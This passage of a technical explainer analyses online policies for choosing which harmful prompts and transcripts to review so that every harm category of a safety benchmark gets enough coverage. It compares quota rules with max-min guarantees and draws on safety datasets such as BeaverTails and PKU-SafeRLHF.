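Dividing the budget equally among the guesses would reduce the guarantee by a further factor equal to their number, about log₂ d. The square-root budgets avoid this loss because each is √2 times the one before, so the last few make up most of the sum. The April 2025 policy, by contrast, guaranteed only $1/(4\sqrt d\,\lceil \log_2 d\rceil)$.

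### When the guarantee beats 1/d

The new guarantee exceeds the random-category policy's 1/d only when √d is greater than 4(2 + √2), or about 13.66, which requires at least 187 categories. For 12 categories, the new guarantee is 0.021, about a quarter of the random-category policy's 0.083.

An evaluator who has the totals can calculate W and use the sharper guarantee of 1/(4W). For 12 categories with plenty of items in each, this gives 0.035, less than half of 1/d, which is 0.083. The sharper guarantee first exceeds 1/d at 100 categories. It drops below 1/d again from 129 to 144 categories, where the policy needs an extra guess, and stays above it from 145 on.

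The effect of d can be seen on the stream where single-label items come first and items with every label follow. With 1,200 slots and 12 categories, the policy with exact totals covers each category about 90 times, compared with 100 for the random-category policy and 1,200 with hindsight. With the 314 risks of AIR-Bench 2024 and a large enough budget, the policy with exact totals reaches 1.2% of the hindsight optimum, compared with 0.3% for the random-category policy.

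Like the impossibility bounds, these guarantees do not predict actual performance. They cover streams that will never occur in practice, and the proof assumes the worst outcome at each step. On the four-category stream, the sharper guarantee was 0.10 and the policy achieved 0.47, while the random-category policy had a guarantee of 0.25 and achieved 0.75. Zargari, Nekouyan and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Online Multi-Class Selection with Group Fairness Guarantee* that worst-case design is "often too pessimistic for practical applications".

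An evaluator could also improve the policy without weakening its guarantee. With 12 categories, the policy uses only about 166 of the 1,200 slots on the stream just described. Filling the others can't reduce any category's coverage, so the evaluator could use them for whatever seems useful, as long as enough slots remain for the items the policy may still accept.

### What a softer objective buys

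The guarantees are small partly because max-min coverage depends on a single category. Hu and colleagues also study generalised means, which take every category into account but can give extra weight to those with low coverage. If $U_k$ is the expected coverage of category k, the generalised mean with parameter p is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} U_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the d-th root of the product of the coverages. Lower values of p put more weight on poorly covered categories, and as p goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum coverage.

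The table gives scores for the two 12-category selections used at the start to illustrate max-min coverage. The last column gives the best possible guarantee for each objective when the evaluator knows the exact totals, leaving out logarithmic factors for p = −1 and p = −2.

| Objective | 107 in eleven, 20 in privacy | 60 in each | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 99.8 | 60 | order 1/log d |
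| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 93.0 | 60 | order 1/log d |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 78.5 | 60 | order $d^{-1/3}$ |
| p = −2 | 58.9 | 60 | order $d^{-2/5}$ |
| Minimum | 20 | 60 | order $d^{-1/2}$ |

For a negative mean with p = −q, the rate is $d^{-q/(2q+1)}$, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the objective becomes stricter. But the softer objectives have better guarantees because they penalize neglected categories less. For example, the selection with only 20 privacy tests still has a clearly higher harmonic mean than the other selection.

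Even the arithmetic mean has a logarithmic loss, because an item with 12 labels adds 12 times as much to the total as an item with one. The evaluator has to decide whether to accept an ordinary item now or save the slot for one with more labels, which may never arrive. If every item has one label, the choice doesn't matter because any K items add the same amount to the total.

For the geometric mean, the policy divides the budget in two. Half of it guarantees every category a base of K/(2d) items, or all of half its total if the category is scarce. In the running example, the base is 50. The other half goes to items that raise several low coverages at once. The score of an item is

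$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \in \text{labels}} \frac{1}{P_k}$$

where $P_k$ is category k's base plus whatever the second half of the budget has already added. The policy accepts an item for as long as its score is above $2\ln(2d+2)/K$, which is 0.0054 in the running example. When the categories are at their base of 50, an item with three labels scores 0.005 and an item with four scores 0.0067, so only the second qualifies. If every item has one label, this half of the budget remains unspent.

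The method comes from *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public Goods with Predictions* (2022), which spreads the first half of the budget equally over all arrivals. That requires knowing the number of arrivals in advance, so Hu and colleagues use the category totals instead. The equally spread base is necessary because a purely greedy rule can do very badly. *Online Nash Social Welfare Maximization with Predictions* (2020), which studies goods divided among recipients, shows that always maximising the current geometric mean can lose a factor proportional to the number of recipients.

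The proven guarantee for the geometric mean is $1/(1+\ln(2d+1)+2\ln(2d+2))$. For 12 categories this is 0.093, barely above the 0.083 that the random-category policy guarantees for every generalised mean. For 314 categories it is 0.049, about 12 times the guarantee for the minimum. But each guarantee is a fraction of the best value of its own objective, so 0.049 doesn't mean the least-covered category gets 12 times as many tests.

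Softening the objective helps less when each item counts for only one category. *The Long Arm of Nashian Allocation in Online p-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2025) studies goods that can be split among $n$ recipients, where a share given to one is lost to the others. The best guarantee in that setting is about $1/\sqrt n$ for the harmonic mean, and it does not get worse under stricter objectives. When items count for all their labels, the harmonic mean still allows a guarantee of about $d^{-1/3}$.

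### Items that contribute different amounts

So far, every item with a category's label has added one to its coverage. An evaluator might instead count a short prompt as 1 and a long, revealing conversation as up to 9. Let κ be the largest possible contribution divided by the smallest, here 9. Hu and colleagues adapt their max-min policy to this case and prove a guarantee of

$$\frac{1}{4(2+\sqrt2)\sqrt{d\kappa}}$$

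The evaluator has to know the exact total contribution to each category, not just the number of items. With κ = 9, the guarantee is a third of the one for equal items. When κ is at most d, no policy can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The loss arises because the totals are now less informative. Nine short prompts add as much to a category's total as one long conversation but take nine slots. An adversary can put the long conversations early and leave only short prompts for later without changing the totals. With a single category, the loss grows only with the logarithm of κ.

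Unequal items weaken the random-category policy's guarantee more, because the policy may fill all its slots with short prompts before the long conversations arrive. Its guarantee falls to 1/(dκ), so the policy with exact totals has the better guarantee once dκ reaches 187. With 12 categories, that happens when the most valuable items count about 16 times as much as the least valuable.

### Reserving part of the budget

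Evaluators may want a minimum number of tests in each category and the most valuable items in the remaining slots. Zargari and colleagues study this version of the problem, in which each arriving item has a value and one or more class labels. The decision-maker wants a high total value without neglecting any class, and knows the range of values in each class but not how many items will arrive.

Their simplest policy reserves a fixed number of slots for each class and fills them with the first items from that class to arrive, whatever their value. It gives the unreserved slots to items whose value exceeds a threshold, which rises as the slots fill up. In the running example, an evaluator could reserve 50 slots per category and use the other 600 for the most serious attacks. Early on, a moderately serious attack would get one of these 600 slots, but the last few would go only to the most serious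 ones.

The policy's competitive ratio compares total value with the best possible total, so it isn't comparable with the 1/d guarantees for the least-covered category. With one class, no reserves and values between 1 and θ, the best possible guarantee is 1/(1 + ln θ). If the most valuable item is worth ten times as much as the least valuable, the guarantee is 0.30.

Zargari and colleagues also propose a policy for proportional fairness. To compare it with an alternative selection, they divide each class's total value under the alternative by its total value under the policy, then average these ratios over the classes. The policy is designed to keep this average low for every alternative. To handle items with several labels, it reserves part of the budget for each class and for each pair of classes.

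This leaves many slots unused when few items overlap. Twelve categories form 66 pairs, so there are 78 reserves, one for each category and each pair. If all items have the same value and the whole budget goes into the reserves, each has about 15 slots. If every item has only one label, the pair reserves stay empty and each category gets about 15 tests, compared with 100 under an even split. The policy can put part of the budget into a common reserve open to all categories, which recovers some of the unused slots but weakens the fairness guarantee.

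Zargari and colleagues experimented with allocating 100 units among three types of request from Google's computing-cluster records, treating each type as a class. The proportional-fairness policy divided the units more evenly, while the policies with fixed reserves achieved a higher total value. But the fixed reserves were only five units per class, so 85 of the 100 units could go to the highest-value requests. Reserves of 33 units per class would have made the split nearly even, provided enough requests of each type arrived.

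## How the number of labels per item changes the bound

The impossibility proofs rely on items that carry nearly every label. For the 314 risks of AIR-Bench 2024, the stream with a hidden category needs an item with 313 labels, and the stream with a hidden group needs one with 297. A single prompt is unlikely to ask for 297 kinds of harm. Hu and colleagues don't study what happens when items have few labels, but short derivations from their model, which are not published theorems, give most of the answer.

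### The quota rule with one label per item

The quota rule reserves K/d slots for each category and fills each reserve with the first items that fit. In the running example, that means 100 slots per category. If at least 100 privacy items arrive, the evaluator accepts the first 100. If fewer arrive, the evaluator accepts them all. With $N_k$ again standing for the number of items of category k in the whole stream,

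$$\text{coverage of } k = \min\left(\frac{K}{d},\, N_k\right)$$

When every item has one label, the quota rule does as well as a selection made in hindsight, measured by the smallest category count. No selection of K items can give all d categories more than K/d each, or include more privacy items than arrive. The rule's competitive ratio is therefore 1, apart from rounding when K/d is not a whole number. This holds for every stream, wherever the privacy items appear in it. The evaluator doesn't need to know the category totals or the length of the stream, and adding categories shrinks the reserves but doesn't lower the ratio.

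Researchers already use quotas to draw prompts from pools. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, called for 200 harmful prompts in 14 hazard categories. The study reserved ten places for each category and filled the other 60 from a collection of real chats, to keep some of the pattern of natural use. Those chats were heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation, so the study also capped each category. Each category ended up with 10 to 25 prompts.

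Using all 200 places for quotas would have raised the minimum from 10 to 14. The same trade-off applies when items arrive in a stream. With one label per item, reserving 70% of the budget guarantees at least 70% of the hindsight optimum and leaves the rest for other aims.

### Items with up to s labels

When items carry several labels, the evaluator accepts an item if any of its categories has room in its reserve. The item counts against only one of those reserves but adds to the coverage of all its categories.

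Each category still gets at least min(K/d, $N_k$) items. If its reserve fills up, it has K/d items. Otherwise, the reserve had room whenever an item with that label arrived, so the evaluator accepted all $N_k$ of them.

Hindsight can now do better than K/d, but only up to a point. If no item has more than s labels, K items carry at most sK labels between them, so the least-covered of the d categories gets at most sK/d. Writing $N_{\min}$ for the total of the scarcest category,

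$$\frac{\text{quota rule}}{\text{hindsight optimum}}\ \ge\ \frac{\min(K/d,\ N_{\min})}{\min(sK/d,\ N_{\min})}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{s}$$

The bound no longer depends on the number of categories. If no item in the running example has more than three labels, the worst-off category gets at least a third of the hindsight optimum, whatever order the items arrive in. The same guarantee holds with 112 or 314 categories, again apart from rounding.

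The ratio can be as low as a third. Suppose 100 single-label items arrive in each of the 12 categories, followed by 1,200 items with three labels each. The late items form four sets of 300, each covering a different three categories. A selector with hindsight would take all the late items and cover every category 300 times. The quota rule fills its slots with the early items and covers every category 100 times. But 100 is still a full even share of the 1,200-item budget, so the evaluator loses only the extra coverage that overlapping labels could have added.

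The quota rule makes no random choices, so its guarantee holds for the sample actually obtained. The random-category policy guarantees only 1/12 of the optimum here, and only on average.

An evaluator can also use overlap to save slots. Instead of charging reserves, they can accept an item whenever one of its categories has fewer than K/d items so far, counting every label. Each acceptance brings at least one category closer to K/d, so the budget still suffices and the guarantee is unchanged. Once every category has K/d items (100 here), the evaluator can use the remaining slots for a second round of quotas. If every item has two labels, and the labels divide the 12 categories into six fixed pairs with plenty of items each, the first round takes only 600 slots. The second brings every category to 200, which is the hindsight optimum.

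The guarantee still holds when a few items have many labels, because the proof works with s as the average number of labels on the K most heavily labelled items in the stream. Suppose 100 items have 11 labels each and all the others have one. The 1,200 most heavily labelled items then have 2,200 labels in total, so a selection made in hindsight can cover the worst-off category at most 183 times, and the quota rule reaches at least 55% of the optimum. Every policy can be limited to 2/d of the optimum only if those K items average at least d/2 labels, which is six in the running example.

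### A limit on every policy when totals are inexact

Without exact totals, no policy can beat 1/s by a wide margin. The proof divides the categories into blocks of s + 1 and hides one category in each block.

In the running example with s = 3, the 12 categories form three blocks of four. First, 400 single-label items arrive in each category. Then 400 three-label items arrive for each block, carrying every label in the block except one, which is the same one for all 400. With hindsight, the evaluator would take 200 of the three-label items from each block and 200 single-label items from the category they lack. This uses all 1,200 slots and covers every category 200 times.

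As before, some category gets 100 or fewer of the early items on average, and the adversary makes that category the missing one in its block, so the ratio is at most 100/200.

In general, let there be one slot per block, one early item per category and one late item per block. Some category has an early acceptance probability of at most 1/(s + 1), while hindsight covers every category with probability 1/2. No policy can therefore guarantee more than

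$$\frac{1/(s+1)}{1/2} = \frac{2}{s+1}$$

This holds for any d that is a multiple of s + 1. As before, copying the items and padding the start of the stream extend the result to larger budgets and to totals that the evaluator knows only approximately.

| Most labels on an item (s) | Quota rule guarantees (1/s) | No policy can guarantee more than (2/(s + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
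| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The two columns always differ by less than a factor of two, so the quota rule's guarantee is more than half of the best possible one. The last row is the original bound for 12 categories.

This argument does not settle what is possible when a policy knows the exact totals, because they would reveal the hidden categories. In the example, each hidden category has 400 items, while the others have 800. Hiding a group of categories in each block avoids this problem. If r is the largest whole number for which r(r − 1) is at most s, blocks of r² categories limit every policy to 2/r. This limit restricts policies only when items have at least six labels, and at six it is 0.67.

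The cap also improves the exact-totals policy of Hu and colleagues. The hindsight optimum is at most s times what the quota rule achieves, instead of d times, so the policy needs fewer guesses and its guarantee becomes $1/(4(2+\sqrt2)\sqrt s)$. This exceeds 1/s only when items carry at least 187 labels. For items with three labels, these arguments show only that the best possible guarantee with exact totals is between 1/3 and 1.

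### How many labels harmful items carry

The largest public count comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), in which crowdworkers judged pairs of a red-team question and a model's answer against 14 harm categories. A pair could belong to several categories. Several people judged most pairs, which brought the dataset to 333,963 records, 55% of them unsafe. Category counts in *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024), which uses the same dataset, add up to about 312,000 labels on some 185,000 unsafe records, or 1.7 labels per record.

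Half of those labels belong to two broad categories, violence and nonviolent unethical behaviour, and only 0.6% to child abuse. If the unsafe records arrived as a stream and an evaluator drew 1,200 at random, about 12 would concern child abuse. The quota rule would reserve 85 slots for each of the 14 categories and fill them all, whatever order the records arrived in, since even child abuse has 1,840 records.

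Harm categories overlap less when prompts are written narrowly. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) reports on 1,250 prompts that annotators at Microsoft wrote to cover sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence. Annotators then labelled every prompt and response separately for each category. The paper's figures imply that the 854 harmful prompts carried exactly one label each. The 141 harmful responses carried 146 labels. This is close to the least overlap one could expect, because there were only four broad categories and the prompts were written to fit them.

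The average number of labels per item is a poor guide to the cap s, because the guarantee depends on the K most heavily labelled items. Every unsafe record in BeaverTails has at least one label, so an average of 1.7 means that no more than about 12% of the 185,000 records can have seven or more. That is still over 20,000 records, far more than 1,200, so the average alone can't rule out a stream with enough heavily labelled items to make the ratio poor. An evaluator who wants to use the guarantee should look at the whole distribution of labels.

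Which labels occur together also matters. Suppose six of the 12 categories never share an item. Then 1,200 slots can't cover each of the six more than 200 times, however much the other categories overlap. The minimum over all 12 therefore can't exceed 200, even in hindsight, and the quota rule reaches at least half of the hindsight optimum, even if some items carry seven labels.

Correlations between labels give a rough idea of this pattern. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) labelled 265,000 question-answer pairs with 19 harm categories in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. The correlation between economic crime and white-collar crime was 0.55. If those two were equally common, more than half of the pairs with one label would also have the other. Insults overlapped noticeably with discrimination, and privacy violations with cybercrime, but most other correlations were low or negative. The researchers generated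 the prompts separately for each category, which probably reduced the overlap. Some items can still carry both labels when the correlation is low.

Ji and colleagues also noticed that finer categories were harder to keep separate. An evaluator who splits economic crime into five kinds of fraud may find that one prompt fits three of them. Adding harm categories can therefore raise s, even though d no longer appears in the guarantee.

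The number of labels per item, s, also depends on the annotation rules. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, one or more annotators could apply several harm categories to the same example. The paper plots the examples in two ways, first by the category that most annotators chose, with ties broken at random, and then by every category that at least one annotator chose. Under the first rule, each unsafe example has one label, and the quota rule is optimal for that count. Under the second, a single annotator's doubtful label is enough to raise s. The first rule works for a stream only if the main label is fixed before the evaluator sees which reserves have room. Otherwise, as in the Santa Claus problem, the evaluator has to decide where each flexible item should count.

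### Nested categories, languages and long transcripts

Some taxonomies give every item several labels by design. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) train safety classifiers on a taxonomy with 16 broad categories, 126 narrower ones and 854 at the lowest level. A text with one lowest-level label also belongs to the two categories above it, so it has three labels if the evaluator counts every level. The prompts described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) can also have a hazard, a subcategory and a sub-subcategory.

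This kind of overlap is harmless because every item that counts towards a narrow category also counts towards the broad one above it, so the least-covered category is always at the lowest level, or tied with one there. An evaluator can therefore set quotas for the lowest level alone. If each item has one label at that level, the competitive ratio is 1, however many levels the taxonomy has. Zeng and colleagues arrange their risks in four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories, and wrote each prompt for one risk at the lowest level. But a budget of 1,200 slots allows only three tests for each of the 314 risks, and one for each of Opir's 854 lowest-level labels.

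Crossing harms with languages has a similar effect if each combination is its own category. Twelve harms in four languages make 48 categories with 25 slots each. A privacy request in Malay still has one label, "privacy in Malay", so the ratio stays at 1. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) balanced languages by translation. They labelled 1,341 texts in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, for six kinds of harm, then had a model translate them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and kept the labels. Every harm therefore has the same coverage in all four languages, although the harms are not equally common.

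Items that mix languages are harder to handle. A message with three harms that switches between Malay and Tamil has six combined labels if the evaluator counts it under both languages. The number of labels multiplies in the same way when one message attacks several user groups.

An evaluator could instead keep two lists and aim for 100 items per harm and 300 per language, without requiring every combination of harm and language. If each item has one harm and one language, an evaluator who chooses after seeing the whole stream can meet both targets on a suitable stream. A quota rule can reserve half the budget for each list, with 50 slots per harm and 150 per language. It then achieves at least half of what is possible in hindsight, whatever order the items arrive in.

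Long agent transcripts are the most likely source of items with many unrelated labels. In a single transcript, an agent that spends a day running a marketing campaign could leak customers' details, defame a competitor, copy protected text and give reckless financial advice. Hu, Wei and Atluri note that risk may accumulate across turns. The figures above cover only single prompts or single answers, and Ghosh and colleagues also exclude hazards that emerge over an extended dialogue from their benchmark.

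If transcripts have up to six labels, the quota rule's guarantee falls to a sixth, because a selection made in hindsight might cover every category 600 times. The quota rule still secures 100 transcripts per category, or all of them where fewer arrive. The evaluator could lower the number of labels per item by splitting each transcript into episodes and treating every episode as an item. But reviewers may have to read much of the earlier transcript to understand an episode, so the same working hours would cover fewer transcripts.

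## Streams that arrive in random or predictable order

The proof with a hidden category depends on the order of the stream. In the running example, the 1,200 items with 11 labels (all except privacy) arrive after the 14,400 single-label items. If these 15,600 items are shuffled, an 11-label item arrives about once every 13 items. The first 156 items, or 1% of the stream, then include about 12 of them, and the chance that they include none is about four in a million.

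The evaluator needs to see only one item with 11 labels to know that privacy is the category to protect. It can therefore let the first 156 items pass, then accept the next 600 privacy items and the next 600 items with 11 labels. About 1,188 of each remain at that point, so every category ends up with 600 items, the same number as if the evaluator had known the whole stream in advance. In the original order, no policy can guarantee more than 17% of that number.

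In the random-order model, an adversary still chooses the items, but they arrive shuffled. In the closely related independent-arrivals model, each item is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Agrawal and Devanur (2014), in *Fast Algorithms for Online Stochastic Convex Programming*, compare random order to sampling without replacement and independent arrivals to sampling with replacement. Any guarantee for random order also holds for independent arrivals. Hu and colleagues, whose bounds concern adversarial arrivals, note that learning from a shuffled stream can be particularly valuable for fairness objectives.

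Shuffling the stream makes no difference to the evaluator if every item has one label, because the quota rule already matches the best selection in hindsight in any order. Shuffling helps when items can have several labels. In the earlier stream, 1,200 single-label items came before 1,200 three-label items, and the quota rule covered each category 100 times, compared with 300 for the best selection in hindsight. If the same 2,400 items arrive shuffled, the rule accepts roughly equal numbers of both kinds and covers each category about 200 times.

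An evaluator who learns from the stream can do better still. They could use the first 240 items only to find out what is coming, accept the roughly 1,080 three-label items that remain, and fill the last 120 slots with single-label items. This covers each category about 280 times, 20 fewer than if they had not needed the sample.

### A plan based on the expected mix

In the simplest case, the evaluator already knows the distribution. *Near Optimal Online Algorithms and Fast Approximation Algorithms for Resource Allocation Problems* (Devanur, Jain and colleagues, 2019) studies a more general problem, maximising the smallest of several kinds of profit under limits on resources. Here the only resource is the K review slots, and each category's coverage is one kind of profit.

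Suppose T items will arrive, and each has label combination j with probability $p_j$. The evaluator solves the earlier linear programme with the expected number of each combination, $T p_j$, in place of the actual items. The solution gives the share $x_j$ of combination-j items to accept, and W, the highest expected coverage that every category can reach.

W is at least as high as the average hindsight optimum. Averaging the hindsight solutions for every possible stream gives a solution that satisfies the programme's constraints, so the programme's optimum can't be worse. A policy that comes close to W therefore also comes close to the average hindsight optimum.

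Accepting each item with probability $x_j$ would use K slots on average, so the policy could easily run over budget. Devanur and colleagues instead use the probability $x_j/(1+\varepsilon)$, where ε is a small margin the evaluator chooses. The expected number of accepted items is then at most K/(1 + ε), and the expected coverage of each category is at least W/(1 + ε).

The actual numbers will vary around these averages. For a sum of independent yes-or-no choices with mean μ, the chance of falling below (1 − ε)μ is less than

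$$e^{-\varepsilon^2\mu/2}$$

A similar formula bounds the probability of overspending. Adding up these probabilities for all d categories and the budget shows that if W is at least of order $\log(d/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, then with probability at least 1 − ε the policy stays within budget and covers every category at least (1 − 2ε)W times. This guarantee applies to the sample actually obtained, not just to an average over many runs.

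In the running example, with equally common categories, one label per item, a long stream and ε = 0.1, the policy accepts about 1,091 items on average and would exceed 1,200 less than once in a thousand runs. Each category gets about 91 items on average, but the category with the fewest typically gets about 76, while the quota rule gives every category 100.

The evaluator can avoid much of this noise by turning the plan into quotas for label combinations. They reserve about $T p_j x_j$ slots for combination j and fill them with the first matching items to arrive. When every item has one label, this is the quota rule. When labels overlap, it reserves slots for the combinations that provide the most coverage.

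### Learning the mix from early arrivals

Devanur and colleagues also give a policy for an evaluator who knows the length of the stream but not the distribution. With ε = 1/8, it uses the first eighth of the stream as a sample and accepts nothing from it. Three stages then cover the next eighth, the next quarter and the final half. Before each stage, the policy solves the linear programme for the items in the preceding part, with a proportional share of the budget, and derives a coverage target from the result. The targets become more accurate as the stages get longer.

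Within a stage, the policy keeps a weight for each category and a single threshold. It accepts an item for review if the weights of the item's categories add up to more than the threshold. Each acceptance lowers the weights of the categories the item covers and raises the threshold, while each arrival raises all the weights slightly and lowers the threshold. A category that has fallen behind therefore gains weight until the policy accepts even items that carry only that label.

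The proof compares this policy with one that is given the distribution. Devanur and colleagues start with an upper bound on the chance that the second policy misses a target or overspends. They then replace its decisions with the learning policy's, one item at a time. The learning policy always makes the choice that minimizes the bound, so no replacement can raise it. Up to constants, the learning policy therefore achieves the same result under the same condition on W.

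Even knowing the full distribution would not relax that condition by much, because in some cases with W of about $\log(d)/\varepsilon^2$, no policy can reduce the loss below order $\varepsilon$.

Earlier methods also learned from a sample, using prices estimated from the early arrivals to decide which later items to accept, but their guarantees required much larger budgets. For problems with m upper limits on resources, Molinaro and Ravi (2012), in *Geometry of Online Packing Linear Programs*, proved a loss of at most ε when each limit is at least of order $m^2\log(m/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. With 12 limits and ε = 0.1, that is about 69,000 if the constant is 1. Gupta and Molinaro (2014), in *How the Experts Algorithm Can Help Solve LPs Online*, reduced the requirement to order $\log(m/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, or about 480 under the same assumptions.

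### Santa Claus in random order

Hajiaghayi and colleagues, who proved the worst-case limit of 1/n for the Santa Claus problem, also studied the problem with items arriving in random order. Each item still goes to only one of n recipients, which here are the harm categories, and is worth between 0 and 1 to each recipient.

An obvious rule is to give each item to the recipient who has the least so far. Its losses can be large because the minimum depends on one recipient at a time and the recipient who matters can change with every item. Hajiaghayi and colleagues replace the minimum with a smoothed version. If $u_k$ is the total for category k, the smoothed minimum is

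$$\phi_\varepsilon(u) = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{-\varepsilon u_k}\right)$$

The smoothed minimum is never above the true minimum and never more than ln(n)/ε below it. The policy assigns each item to the category where it increases the smoothed minimum most. In effect, this gives category k a weight proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon u_k}$. With ε = 0.1, a category that is 10 items behind another has about 2.7 times the other's weight. The policy can still choose the category that is ahead if the item is worth much more there.

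Halfway through the stream, the policy resets its totals to zero because the items in a shuffled stream aren't independent. If unusually many privacy items have already arrived, fewer remain. The reset limits how much each decision depends on earlier items, which keeps the loss in the proof small.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that the expected value of the smallest total is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{OPT} - O\!\left(\frac{\log n}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

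where OPT is the hindsight optimum. The ratio is therefore about 1 − ε once OPT is at least of order $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$. The policy splits items into fractions, but assigning whole items at random, with the fractions as probabilities, preserves the guarantee up to constants.

They also prove that no policy can reach 1 − ε on every shuffled stream if OPT is below order log(n)/ε. This is because a small category may not show up early enough. Suppose 11 categories each have k items that fit nowhere else, while privacy depends on k flexible items that fit any category. If no item that fits only violent crime has arrived yet, the evaluator can't tell whether violent crime or privacy needs the flexible items, and will give some of them to the wrong one.

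Shuffling helps much more when every category has many items. With k = 20, there is about a 76% chance that the first tenth of the stream is missing at least one of the 11 categories. With k = 100, the chance is about 0.03%.

### Several labels under one budget

The Santa Claus results don't cover items that count for several categories at once. The policy of Devanur and colleagues handles such items, but they prove its guarantee for independent arrivals. For random order, the closest result comes from Gupta and Molinaro, who allow lower limits as well as upper ones. An evaluator could set an upper limit of 1,200 slots and a minimum coverage for each of the 12 categories.

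If some selection meets all these limits in hindsight, Gupta and Molinaro's algorithm can find one online that meets them up to a relative error of ε, with probability 1 − δ. This requires each limit to be at least of order $\log(m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, where m is the number of limits, here 13. The evaluator can plan for slightly fewer than 1,200 slots to leave room for the error.

The evaluator may also want to maximize total severity while meeting these minimums. The policy then needs an estimate of the highest total it can reach. Estimating this from early arrivals works only if relaxing the minimums slightly would not raise the total much. Otherwise, a small sampling error can make the estimate far too high.

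Agrawal and Devanur cover an even wider range of objectives, including max-min coverage, but their general guarantee is of little use when the budget is small and the stream is long. It allows coverage to fall short by order $\sqrt{T\log d}$. For Gray Swan's 8.5 million conversations and 12 categories, that is about 4,600 items, nearly four times the budget. The general method may also overrun its limits slightly.

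The table shows how much hindsight coverage per category the other results require to keep the loss to about 10%. It sets all unknown constants to 1, so the numbers indicate only rough scale.

| Result | Coverage per category | 12 categories | 314 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category per item, random order: achievable above this (Hajiaghayi and colleagues) | ln(d)/ε² | 250 | 575 |
| One category per item, random order: impossible below this (Hajiaghayi and colleagues) | ln(d)/ε | 25 | 57 |
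| Several labels, independent arrivals (Devanur and colleagues) | ln(d/ε)/ε² | 480 | 805 |
| Several labels, random order, 5% chance of failure (Gupta and Molinaro) | ln((d + 1)/0.05)/ε² | 555 | 875 |

The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of categories, so going from 12 to 314 roughly doubles it. But a fixed budget also leaves fewer items for each category. With 314 categories and fewer than four single-label items for each, the guarantees are too weak to be useful.

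With 12 categories and a coverage of 100, the formulas in the table give losses of about 16% to 24%. Overlapping labels help here because the condition depends on the coverage available in hindsight, not on K/d. If three-label items raise that coverage to 300, the loss given by Devanur and colleagues' formula falls from about 20% to 12%.

### Specialist reviewers and small groups

All these results assume that any slot can go to any item. The problem is harder when only some reviewers can handle certain items, even if the evaluator knows how often each kind will arrive. Ma, Xu and Xu (2020) study this case in *Group-level Fairness Maximization in Online Bipartite Matching*. They look at the share of each group's requests that gets served and try to make the lowest share as high as possible.

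Their difficult example is equivalent to a team of n specialists with one slot each. Requests come in n rare kinds, each of which only one specialist can review, and a common kind that anyone can review. About n requests arrive in total, nearly all of them common. With hindsight, the team would keep a specialist free if a rare request that only they can review is coming, and use the others for common requests. A team that never turns away a request it could serve achieves at most half of the best result possible with hindsight, and no policy can achieve more than 0.732 of it. Ma and colleagues give a policy that always achieves at least 0.632 of it.

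The limit of 0.732 need not apply if the specialists have many slots each, if no kind of request is rare, or if total demand is far above or below capacity. For 12 specialists with 100 slots each, the paper's formula guarantees at least 0.96. In its simulations with ride-hailing data from Chicago, online allocation was also hardest when supply and demand were about equal. An evaluator with one slot for every 7,000 conversations is far from that balance.

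Ma and colleagues prove that first come, first served is optimal when there is one shared budget and each group has one kind of request. The result depends on measuring the share of each group's requests that are served, not the number. If 2% of arrivals concern privacy, first come, first served spends about 24 of 1,200 selections on privacy. This selection is perfectly even by their measure but very uneven by max-min coverage, so an evaluator should check which objective a policy's fairness guarantee refers to.

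Small groups are a problem in refugee resettlement too. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) considers an agency that assigns arriving refugees to locations with limited capacity. The agency wants high employment overall and a minimum average chance of a job for each group. The paper's basic method applies a penalty for using each location's capacity and gives extra weight to the job prospects of groups that need help. A group's possible shortfall from its minimum shrinks with the square root of the group's size. If the constant in this bound were 1, the possible shortfall would be about 3 percentage points for a group of 1,200 people but 29 points for a group of 12.

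Freund and colleagues fix this by keeping some capacity in reserve and occasionally giving a struggling group its best available place. In tests on data from the United States and the Netherlands, this approximately met every group's minimum and reduced total employment by at most about 1% compared with the basic method. Reserving slots for rare harm categories applies the same idea.

They also prove an impossibility result for max-min fairness, which sets the minimum at the highest level that the agency could have secured for every group with hindsight. No algorithm can, with high probability, bring both the shortfall from this minimum and the loss in total employment close to zero as the number of cases grows. This is partly because the minimum depends on who arrives. One late case from a group with poor prospects can lower it for everyone, so the agency doesn't know until the end how much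 total employment it should have given up.

This result should caution an evaluator who wants both the most even and the most severe selection that could have been found in hindsight. It doesn't rule out max-min coverage alone on a shuffled stream.

### Traffic that changes over time

Real streams rarely arrive in random order, because weekday traffic differs from weekend traffic and the mix changes over a day. Devanur and colleagues let an adversary choose a different distribution for each item, even in response to the policy's earlier decisions. They prove near-optimal results against three benchmarks, and the more demanding benchmarks require more advance information.

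- The easiest benchmark is the optimum for the worst distribution that occurs, as if the whole stream came from it. The policy needs only that one number.
- A harder one is the average of the optima for all the distributions. The policy needs the optimum for each point in the stream.
- The hardest is the optimum for the whole changing stream. The policy needs to know how many slots the best plan would use at each point and how much coverage each category would gain.

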